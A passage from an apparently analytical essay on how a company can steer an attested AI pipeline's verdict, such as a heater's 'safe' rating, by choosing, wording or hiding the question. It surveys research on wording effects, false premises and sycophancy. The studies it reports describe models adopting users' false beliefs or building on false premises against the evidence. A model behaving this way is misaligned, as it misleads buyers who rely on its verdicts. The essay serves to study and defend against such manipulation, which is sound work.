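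Escudé assumes that senders can prove something about what they found but nothing directly about how they looked for it. But a certificate that binds the question to the answer proves how the company looked. Without that certificate, a careful buyer has to judge a signed "safe" as if it answered the most slanted question the pipeline would accept. If the operator blocked heavily leading questions, the most slanted one left would be the leading question, and a "safe" with its question hidden would justify 54.5% confidence. The company would then lose nothing by hiding its question.

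A company could even gain by hiding which question was asked, if it could prove how the question was chosen. Suppose an enclave picked at random between the two slanted questions, using the heavily leading one 28% of the time and the leading one otherwise, and published those odds but never the pick. An answer of "safe" would leave buyers just over 50% confident that it was correct, and the approval rate would be 58.9%, compared with 53.9% for the leading question alone.

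### Why companies should reveal their questions, and why they may not

If a company can prove which question it asked but doesn't, buyers can reasonably wonder why. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed the classic argument that sellers will end up disclosing everything. Economists call this unravelling.

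Suppose three heater companies each asked a different one of the three questions and got the answer "safe". If buyers don't know which company asked which question, they are 58% confident in each heater, the average of 79.4%, 54.5% and 41.4%. If buyers pay more for a heater they trust more, the company that asked the neutral question will want to publish it, because that raises their confidence to 79.4%. The average for the other two then falls to 48%, below the threshold for approval. The company that asked the leading question now has to publish too, because buyers would be 54.5% confident in its heater if they knew the question. Buyers can then infer which question the last company asked, even if it doesn't publish.

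Milgrom's proof uses the averaging rule again. A salesman may hold back data about a product but may not lie about it. Whatever the data are, he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. But the buyer's estimates under his reports and under full disclosure must both average to the buyer's starting estimate, so the two must be equal in every case. The salesman has therefore hidden nothing that matters to the buyer.

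Milgrom states that this depends on communication being free and on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is withholding information. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favourable ones.

Disclosure also does little for buyers who cannot tell how leading a question is. If they treat every question as neutral, the company can publish the heavily leading one and still get approval 71.7% of the time. Even experts may misjudge which way a question pushes a model, because the same phrase can push different models in opposite directions, as it did in Parikh's tests.

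However, buyers can do better with a partial understanding of the question than with a full one. Suppose they can tell a slanted question from a neutral one but not how slanted it is. If they accepted slanted questions, the company would ask the heavily leading one, so they have to reject all slanted questions. The company then asks the neutral question, and buyers are right 90% of the time. When they know exactly how slanted every question is, they are right only 74.9% of the time, because the company can use the leading question to bring them barely past 50%.

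Unravelling also fails if buyers cannot tell whether a silent company had anything to disclose. Escudé credits this point to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988), who studied senders that may have no evidence to show. A sender with bad news can then pretend to have no evidence. Something similar could happen while attestation services are new, if some companies use an older certificate that doesn't cover the question. Suppose these companies all honestly asked the neutral question. If they make up at least 38% of all companies, a "safe" report with no question attached is reliable enough on average to get approval. The other companies can then ask the heavily leading question, leave it out of the report, and appear to be using the older certificate. They get approval 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% if they disclosed the leading question.

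In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study a seller who chooses which test to take and whether to disclose the result. In equilibrium, these choices make the product's value as low as possible when the seller discloses nothing. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for certification. For the heater, a retailer might do the equivalent by accepting only answers to the neutral question.

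Finally, people may not be suspicious enough of a hidden question. In the laboratory disclosure game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. In the heater example, the sender gains more by hiding the heavily leading question than by showing it if more than about 75% of buyers assume that a missing question was neutral. That is a large share, but people who buy a heater once every few years get little feedback. A regulator who handles hundreds of these certificates would have more chance to learn.

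### When the company already knows the truth

The example so far assumes that the company is as uncertain as its buyers about whether the heater is safe. In practice its engineers may know, and then its choice of question could reveal some of what they know.

Perez-Richet (2014), in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, analyses a sender who knows whether it is the good or the bad type and then picks a test from a limited set. The receiver sees which test the sender picks. A bad sender always wants to pass for a good one, so it picks the same test a good sender would, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type from the choice.

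The question they settle on is harder to predict. None of the three questions here can prove that the sender is good, and in that case almost any choice can persist, as long as buyers treat every other question as a sign of an unsafe heater. A convention of asking the neutral question could survive this way, but so could a worse one. Perez-Richet applies three stricter criteria for reasonable beliefs, and all three select the outcome best for the good sender.

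Knowing whether its heater is safe doesn't change which of the three questions a company asks. A company with a safe heater prefers the leading question, which gets it approved 98% of the time, and a company with an unsafe heater has to ask the same question and is approved 35% of the time. But suppose the pipeline also had a very accurate question, with *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.05. A company that didn't know whether its heater was safe would avoid this question, because it would be approved only 33.2% of the time. A company that knew its heater was safe would choose it to raise its chance of approval from 98% to 99%, and a company with an unsafe heater would have to do the same, which would lower its chance from 35% to 5%. The sender's private knowledge can therefore help buyers, as long as they see the question.

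### When the sender can manipulate the inputs

A fixed pipeline protects its documents from the company, but the company may have influenced them earlier, for instance by sending the laboratory a specially prepared heater. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study tests whose inputs can be falsified. Their main example is car makers that installed software to reduce emissions only during official testing. In their model, a designer on the receiver's side sets the test, and the party seeking approval can secretly falsify its inputs, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie.

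The best test sets a higher pass mark than the receiver needs. Suppose a heater is acceptable if it scores at least 60 on a safety scale, and faking each extra point costs its maker a twentieth of what approval is worth. With a pass mark of 60, the maker of a heater that truly scores 45 can fake the missing 15 points for three quarters of the value of approval. With a pass mark of 80, the maker of a heater that scores 60 can just afford to fake the missing 20 points, but for any lower-scoring heater, faking a pass would cost more than approval is worth. Every acceptable heater therefore passes, some with faked scores, and every unacceptable one fails. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification.

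Testing works less well when faking is easy. The designer then has to sometimes approve some unacceptable products, so that their makers have less reason to cheat. If faking takes no effort, the designer can get useful information only by detecting the faking. The test can then lower the value of a good result in proportion to the amount of faking.

Their model does not cover the choice of question, because in it the party seeking approval doesn't set the test. It does apply to a false statement in the question, such as an invented laboratory result. Typing a false statement takes almost no effort, so buyers are protected only if they can detect it.

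### When the wording also influences the buyer

In the examples above, the question changes how the pipeline answers, while the buyer's starting confidence stays at 30%. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) instead models a sender who first chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, that sets the receiver's starting belief in a way that need not be rational. The sender also has a rule for sending signals that depend on the facts, such as larger discounts on some products than on others. The receiver starts from the belief set by the framing and updates correctly on these signals.

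A small change in the judge's starting belief can have a large effect on the conviction rate. In Dütting and colleagues' version of the courtroom example, the prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper prints the rule the other way round, but its figures fit only this version.) If the judge starts out 33% confident of guilt, a recommendation to convict raises that to 49.6%, and the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises the starting point to 33.3%, the same recommendation brings the judge to the 50% needed to convict, and the conviction rate rises from zero to about 66%.

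Dütting and colleagues show that such jumps in the sender's payoff are common when the signalling rule is fixed. The jumps make it risky to rely on a slightly wrong estimate of how people will react. Even with perfect estimates, finding the best framing is computationally hard in general. When the sender can also adjust the signalling rule, the payoff changes smoothly, so small errors reduce it only slightly. In the paper's experiments, language models estimated how consumers would react to a slogan and searched for better ones. The models stood in for the human audience and did not judge the product.

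A framing that influences the buyer changes *p*, and knowing *a* and *b* doesn't help the buyer correct for that. Slanting a question put to a machine changes *a* and *b* instead, and a buyer who knows the new values can correct for them.

A published question can influence both the pipeline and the buyer, since both read it. Suppose the heavily leading question's praise for the heater raised buyers' belief that it is safe from 30% to 38% before they saw the answer. A "safe" answer would then raise that belief to just over 50%, and approvals would go from 0% to 71.7%. The praise could also backfire by making buyers suspicious. Hiding the question removes this direct influence, but it also takes away the information buyers need to correct for the question's effect on the pipeline.

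## How far equivalent wordings move an answer

The heater example used invented values for *a* and *b*. The clearest evidence about real models comes from experiments that ask the same question in equivalent wordings. If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong.

For a yes/no question, the rate of contradiction is also how often the heater company can choose the verdict by privately asking "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" once each. If the pipeline answers "yes" to both, the company can publish the answer to the first question. If it answers "no" to both, the company can publish the answer to the second. If the answers are consistent, they give the same verdict, so the company has no choice.

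### Questions that name an answer

Kim and colleagues built their FramingQA benchmark from 756 cases: 294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 simulated household tasks for a robot. Specialists decided the right answer to each case, a language model drafted different ways of asking about it, and the specialists accepted or rejected the drafts. All but 662 of the resulting 54,756 questions suggest an answer, usually by naming it, and some also mention a case detail that seems to support an answer.

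In one legal case, somebody wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks which part of the company to name. The task is to classify the query, and the right label is "courts". In the published example, the model answers "yes" to all four of these questions:

- "Is this a courts question?"
- "This is not a courts question, correct?"
- "Is this a consumer question?"
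- "This is not a consumer question, correct?"

Kim and colleagues count "consumer" as a wrong label, which is debatable because their own definition of a consumer question includes small claims about the quality of a service. But the model's answers about both labels are contradictory, so some of them are wrong whichever label is right.

The nine open models in the study also answered multiple-choice versions. Their accuracy was 55–62% when the question was neutral, 70–90% when it leaned towards the right option, and 48–62% when it leaned towards a wrong one. The last range understates how much naming a wrong option can lower accuracy, because it averages three kinds of question. The templates for one kind cite evidence for a wrong answer but still name the right one, and models scored 67–85% on these, higher than on neutral questions. When the question simply named a wrong option, accuracy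 ranged from 28% to 61%, depending on the model.

Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model got every version of a case right. On multiple choice, the nine models did so for 1% to 35% of cases. On yes/no questions, which averaged about 63 versions per case, no model did so for any case. This was a hard test for models that got only 52–61% of individual yes/no questions right, when guessing would score 50%. Half of the yes/no questions were negated, and in ordinary English a bare "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean either "that's incorrect" or "no, it isn't one".

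Kim and colleagues cut off answers after 8 tokens on yes/no questions and 16 on multiple choice, so the models had no room to reason in writing or explain what they meant. FramingQA therefore measures a model's immediate response, and a pipeline that works through the heater's test reports before answering could do much better.

The errors were concentrated in particular cases, and rewording had almost no effect on some others. In 51.5% of cases, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered every multiple-choice question that leaned towards a wrong option. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so in only 1.5%.

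The effect was small in the robot tasks, where GPT-4.1 mini was given instructions with a stated purpose. The model completed 55% of the work when the purpose suited the instruction and 52% when the two conflicted, as when "for clearing the table" was followed by an instruction to put things on the table.

### Opposite questions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 models as judges of text. They asked each model a question and its opposite, such as whether a response was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. In the other tasks, the models judged whether an answer was true, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a chatbot had given real help towards a forbidden goal. The prompts told the models to reason before answering.

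The contradiction rate, averaged over the four tasks, ranged from 66% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to just under 6% for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2% of the toxicity questions but 11% of those about forbidden goals. Models often justified both incompatible verdicts with flawed reasoning, so a plausible explanation alongside a signed answer would not show that the model would have answered the opposite question consistently. Hwang and colleagues report no comparison with repeats of the same question, so some of the 6% may be ordinary variation between runs.

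Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, but a model that approves of an action should not also oppose it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that all the models they tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in such dilemmas, while people did not. The wording of the question therefore influenced these models' decisions even when the action stayed the same.

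In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that somebody "should" or "should not" take an action. They counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. Changing "should" to "should not" raised endorsement from 24% to 77% among four small open models and from 25% to 34% among eight American commercial models. It lowered endorsement from 37% to 21% among four Chinese models.

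These figures exaggerate the change in the models' views. Somebody who disagrees that a person should not do something may think only that the action is permissible. More importantly, two people read 198 of the responses and found that 39 of the 102 apparent endorsements were not genuine, mostly because the model's written reasoning opposed the action. The format made models give their decision before their reasoning. In a dilemma about robbing a shop to pay for a daughter's surgery, apparent endorsement among the American models rose from 40% to 98%, but many of these models may have used "disagree" to mean that they disagreed with robbery. A sender can still exploit this confusion by publishing only the one-word decision, though a reader who also saw the reasoning might notice it.

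### Why close cases move most

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on leading models, from 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each of 20 dilemmas appeared in "approve" and "oppose" versions, with "yes" and "no" printed in both orders. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when endorsing it requires the answer "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when endorsing it requires "no". The difference *p*₊ − *p*₋ is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for a model that always answers "no".

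Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning switched off, though the exact figure is uncertain because the data are incomplete. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the words themselves and −0.21 to a preference for whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 without reasoning and would have passed a simple test that asks opposite questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, the model leaned by 0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question.

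Wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. θ is how strongly the model favours the action, from −1 to 1, and comes from separate questions that ask for ratings on a numerical scale. *m* is how far the wording shifts the model, and *s* is how gradually its answers change as θ rises.

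Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. A model with no preference (θ = 0) then endorses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. A model that strongly favours it (θ = 0.8) does so 99% and 95% of the time. The wording shifts both models equally, but it changes the answer much more often for the model with no preference. If the heater's pipeline works in a similar way, the company will gain little from rewording the question when the test reports are clearly good or clearly bad, and a lot when they are borderline.

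So a model can also look steady because the test questions were easy for it. Gemini 3 Flash showed little overall bias, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted formula showed two large biases in opposite directions.

Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify those statements. The classifications closely matched the numerical ratings, so much of the inconsistency seems to come from forcing a decision into "yes" or "no".

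### Gains and losses

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, kept the yes/no question the same and varied how the scenario stated the probabilities. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. One version of a scenario might give an 80% chance of success and another a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models then recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

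The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of comparisons, nearly always by moving into or out of "uncertain". It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Going from the loss wording to the gain wording changed "no" to "uncertain" in about 20% of comparisons and "uncertain" to "yes" in about 10%. The heater company would benefit from the second change if buyers needed a "yes", and from both if they only needed the absence of a "no".

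Ordinary randomness explains little of the disagreement between gain and loss wordings. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 34.3% of the time between gain and loss wordings. When the prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between gain and loss wordings fell to 6.7%, about the same as for repeats.

The effect may be weaker for the heater. On a five-point scale, the loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. The heater's 99% pass rate is well outside that range. The pipeline's documents may also give both the passes and the failures, whichever the company mentions.

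Wang and Zhang (2026) found a much larger effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote in which everyone alive must choose A or B, and people who choose B die if too few others do the same. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one description and 68.8% with the other.

Wang and Zhang call the two descriptions logically equivalent, and the outcomes match except in an exact tie, which one description leaves open. But the descriptions emphasize different facts. The one that led to few choices of B states that anyone who picks A will survive. The other doesn't state this outright, but does state that everyone will survive if most people pick B.

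The best answer in this task also depends on what other people do. Somebody who wants to save lives has good reason to pick B only if most others will. The other voters presumably read the same description, so its wording is evidence about how they will vote. A model can therefore reasonably answer differently under the two descriptions. The 64.5-point difference shows that wording can strongly steer this kind of choice, but it is a poor guide to how often models contradict themselves about a fact.

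### The order of the options

The company could also put the options in either order, asking "Safe or unsafe?" or "Unsafe or safe?" *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarizes work from 2023 that found that models favoured options in particular positions and that reordering the options could change accuracy by roughly 13% to 75%.

Newer models are far more consistent when questions have clear answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on the admission test for American law schools changed the results on 0.5–6.2% of questions for leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and on 25–30% for small models. The changes went in both directions about equally, which fits random variation better than a preference for one position. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options changed at most 2.4% of the answers that Gemma 4 31B gave on three easy classification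 tasks.

These results may reflect the questions more than the models. GPT-5 got almost 99% of the law school questions right, so few can have been close calls. *Bits or permutations?* cites a 2026 experiment by Tamba on four commercial models, which detected a preference for particular positions only when accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%.

Order matters more when no answer is clearly correct. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes arms-control questions with two options in random order. A model that ignored the order would pick the first option about half the time. Gemini did, but Claude picked it 45% of the time and GPT 38%. GPT's split of 38 to 62 implies that the order determined at least 24% of its choices. In another set of two-option questions, all three models picked the first option almost half the time, so the effect also depends on the subject.

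Moving an option can also change whether a model answers. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), changing only the position of the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions about social bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgments were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

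### Legal questions and written rules

Many questions for an attested pipeline would involve applying a rule, such as a safety standard or a contract, to facts. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 6,725 US Supreme Court cases in its benchmark, FRAGILE. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to rule for one side or the other in each case. A language model then retold the case to emphasize values favouring the side that the ruling model had not chosen.

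The retellings changed 40–49% of the rulings. Ordinary paraphrases of the same cases changed 19–25%, so roughly half of the effect is instability that would appear with any rewording. Stressing the short-term consequences of one ruling and the long-term consequences of the other changed 23–27%, only slightly more than paraphrases did. More vivid language had no clear effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

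The retellings are not strictly equivalent wordings. The paper's example, which is not a legal one, describes a social media post with a harmful ideology as either "unsafe for people" or a contested idea that opens a debate. The facts may be the same, but a judge could reasonably learn something from each description. Still, an interested party would write in much this way, so the experiment fairly tests what a sender could do to a small model.

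Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, kept the meaning of the rules much closer across wordings. They wrote 12 rules for judging how well a counsellor had handled a conversation. Each rule had a positive and a negative form with the same meaning. It also had a form that opened with a condition, such as "if the client has not asked for advice", and one that stated the same limit as an exception at the end. The rules existed in Korean and English.

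In October 2026, six low-cost models applied these rules to 60 real conversations and 144 invented ones. A model gave different verdicts under two equivalent forms in 11–15% of cases. With Korean rules and the invented conversations, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude drafted all the materials, which may have helped the Claude models.

For example, one Korean rule was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized the conversation, but it reversed the double negative and judged that this violated the rule. Safety standards often contain negations and exceptions, so the heater company could look for a similar mistake by restating the standard in its question.

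### Size, reasoning and newer models

Larger open models usually give steadier answers. The table shows accuracy on FramingQA's multiple-choice questions when the question named an option without citing any evidence.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Right option named | Wrong option named | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 |
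| Gemma 3 | 27 | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |
| Mistral | 7 | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 |
| Mistral | 24 | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 |

The larger models did worse than the smaller ones when the question named the right option and better when it named a wrong one, so they seem to have relied less on the question as a hint.

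The judges in the study by Hwang, Lee and colleagues also improved with size, but unevenly and by less as they grew larger. The contradiction rate fell from 66% to 24% to 8% as Llama models grew from 1 to 8 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5's rate rose from 17% at 7 billion parameters to 26% at 14 billion, because the larger model contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity questions. GPT-4o's rate was 7.6%, only about two points above GPT-5's.

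Newer leading models are not reliably more consistent than slightly older ones. When a question was reworded from gains to losses, GPT-5 changed its recommendation 33% of the time and the older, smaller GPT-4.1-mini 29%, though GPT-4o-mini did so 63% of the time. Neither release date nor size predicted which of the ten models in Huang's study had the most bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often irrelevant cues, such as a longer answer, swayed AI judges. Beyond chance, the cues changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 for the median 2026 judge, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results show a similar lack of recent progress, although the cues are not equivalent wordings.

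Whether a trend appears can depend on the wording of the control question. Parikh's earlier work found that newer GPT and Claude models increasingly resisted questions ending in "right?". *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) extended the test to 106 models and found the same trend when the control question was "Is Luna the better choice?", but old and new models resisted equally when it was "Should I go with Luna?" Listing both names before asking whether Luna was better cut the average share of "yes" answers from 48% to 31%.

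Reasoning before answering has a clearer benefit. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in Huang's test 0.70 closer to zero. In the negation study, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to wording than the version without reasoning, though the measure included some non-equivalent wordings. In Wang and Zhang's vote, changing the description made a difference of 25 points among models that showed their reasoning and 76 points among the rest, but these were different models and may have differed in other ways.

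Reasoning does not remove every bias, however. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the effect of the printed order but left the preference for a particular word. Models also don't always reason when asked. On the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of Huang's questions. If the heater's pipeline lets the model decide how much to think, the model's answers may be less steady on questions that look easy than on hard ones.

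Han and Kim also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model whose reasoning users cannot switch off. On the invented conversations, it gave different verdicts under equivalent rules in 0–3.5% of cases. Han and Kim can't tell whether its size or its reasoning explains this rate. About 9.5% of its verdicts are missing, mostly because its answers reached the length limit. If those were the harder cases, the true rate could be higher.

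## How assumptions, stated beliefs and personas in a question move an answer

Besides rewording a question, a sender can add content to it, such as a claim about the heater, an opinion, the name of an authority, or a role for the model to play. The added content may change which answer is right.

One way to tell is to imagine a careful expert who has read the same test reports as the pipeline and knows that the company wants to hear "safe". If the company adds that an outside laboratory found no faults last month, the expert will ask for the laboratory's report and give the claim little weight until it arrives. If the company adds that two heaters caught fire last year, the expert will probably believe it, because the company has no reason to make that up. If the company adds "I'm sure it is safe", the expert's answer won't change, because the expert already knew what the company wanted.

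A role can change the question. "You are an inspector of hospital equipment. Is it safe?" implies a stricter standard than "Is it safe?" alone, so the expert could fairly answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Adding "Explain it to a homeowner" should change the wording of the answer but not its conclusion.

The imaginary expert knows who typed the question and why, but the pipeline usually lacks this information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that people should judge a model's change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a model is not at fault for relying on a false but credible laboratory result. The buyer still gets the wrong answer, so it matters how much such claims change a model's answers.

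### False premises

"Why is the heater safer than its rivals?" presupposes that it is safer. A model can correct the premise or build on it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim to the models at five strengths:

- a neutral question
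- a question that tentatively suggests the claim is true
- a question that takes supporting evidence for granted
- a request to write an article supporting the claim
- a demand for such an article, with citations

Another language model classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400. The table gives averages over all five strengths. For GPT-5 Mini, "without reasoning" means its minimal reasoning setting.

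| Model | Rejected false claims, without reasoning | With reasoning | Agreed with true claims, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% | 87% | 86% |

With reasoning, the models left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged on average, and 37–70% at the strongest level. These averages overstate the effect of the premise because they include neutral questions, which a model can get wrong through ignorance alone. At the strongest level, the prompts also request a one-sided article, so a model that writes one may simply be following instructions.

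Reasoning helped, but part of the two Qwen models' improvement was a greater readiness to disagree, since they rejected more false claims and also agreed with fewer true ones. Reasoning also made neutral replies rarer. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model's reasoning picked out favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. About 12% involved invention, almost always in response to a request for an article.

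These figures can stand in, very roughly, for the *a* and *b* of the heater example. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning agreed with 86% of true claims and at most 26% of false ones. A buyer who starts 30% confident and sees such a model agree should end up at least 58% confident. That would be enough for approval, but the calculation pools all five strengths, and a company would not choose among them at random.

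Models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they make up answers to questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports on a language model that runs on users' own devices. It made up an answer to 69% of 110 such questions, while three comparable models did so between 7% and 26% of the time. The on-device model almost never refused a question that did have an answer, so it wasn't cautious in general. The independent body that builds the heater's pipeline could therefore give away a lot of control by picking the wrong model.

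In mathematics, the corresponding test is to ask for a proof of a false statement. *It agrees because you pushed back*, a guide to spotting sycophancy, cites BrokenMath, a benchmark that Petrov and colleagues published in October 2025. GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, tried to prove the false statements in 29% of cases, the lowest rate among ten models. A reader can check a proof step by step, which is harder to do with an explanation of why one heater is safer than another.

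A reply can correct a premise and still build on it. *MedRedFlag* (2026), a benchmark of patients' questions that contain false assumptions, scores separately whether a reply addresses the assumption and whether it goes on to answer the question as posed. For the heater, the pipeline might write that its documents contain no comparison with rivals and then list features that "make it safer". The company can't edit the signed reply, but it can quote the list in an advertisement and leave the rest behind a link.

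*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that false premises are far more common in many benchmarks than in people's real questions, and warns that models which check premises badly give worse answers to ordinary questions. The warning applies to anyone who wants the heater's pipeline to check every question for false premises. The rarity of false premises in real questions is less reassuring for a buyer, because a sender who benefits from a false premise can include one every time.

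### Stated beliefs

In the heater example, sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence, but researchers also use the word for many other behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour in them into eight kinds. A paper could cover several kinds. Forty-four papers covered models that contradict a correct factual answer to side with the user, and 30 covered models that openly adopt the user's opinion on a matter of judgment. Some covered flattery, comforting language, or silence about a mistaken premise.

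The differences affect which model looks safest. Ye and colleagues cite one benchmark that ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and another that ranks it as the least. The first is based on users' objections to factual answers, and the second on personal advice. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. A buyer would therefore learn little from a claim that the heater's model is "not sycophantic" without the name of the test.

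Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest tests on factual questions in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They put 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese web searches to Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, with and without the sentence "I believe the answer is Yes" or "I believe the answer is No". The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

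When the stated belief was wrong, the share of correct answers fell by at most 5.2 percentage points, and in one of the six settings it hardly changed. Individual answers changed much more. Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain". Since its overall accuracy fell so little, many other answers almost certainly became correct. A false belief wouldn't explain those improvements, so some of the changes are probably ordinary variation between runs.

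The results most useful to a sender are those for questions on which the model was undecided. With reasoning on, 56% of Qwen's "uncertain" answers and 40% of Doubao's changed to the wrong answer the user had suggested. In all three models, reasoning made correct answers less likely to become uncertain and uncertain answers more likely to follow the user's false belief. If borderline test reports would otherwise lead the pipeline to answer "uncertain", one confident sentence from the company might be enough to change the answer to "safe".

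Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how hard a suggestion pushes it. They measure both on a logarithmic scale:

lead = log *P*(own answer) − log *P*(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose the pipeline gives "unsafe" a probability of 80% and "safe" 20%, a lead of 1.39. A sentence with a push of 1.5 makes "safe" slightly more likely than "unsafe". If "unsafe" had started at 99%, the same sentence would lower it only to 96%. As with the wording effects Huang measured, a push of a given size matters most in close cases.

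Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 versions of small open models, ranging from raw models, trained only to predict text, to finished assistants. Even the raw models gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from an unreliable source. Later training made the models hold their answers more firmly but also taught them to back down in conversation. When a user objected and named another answer, most of the finished models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. So a pipeline that accepts follow-up messages could lose the protection that clear evidence gives.

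Recent leading models differ greatly in how often they adopt an answer suggested in the question. Shapira and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer from the user. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had at first got wrong, so these aren't error rates. When the same suggestions came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less swayed by the user than Sonnet 5 was, but it also rejected good information.

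Shapira and colleagues conclude that models are sycophantic largely because they give the user's claim too much weight as evidence. In support, they found that models followed the user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. Instructions against sycophancy made models defer less to reliable sources as well as to users. An operator who adds such an instruction to the heater's pipeline should therefore check that the pipeline still responds to genuine corrections.

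### Turning a statement into a question

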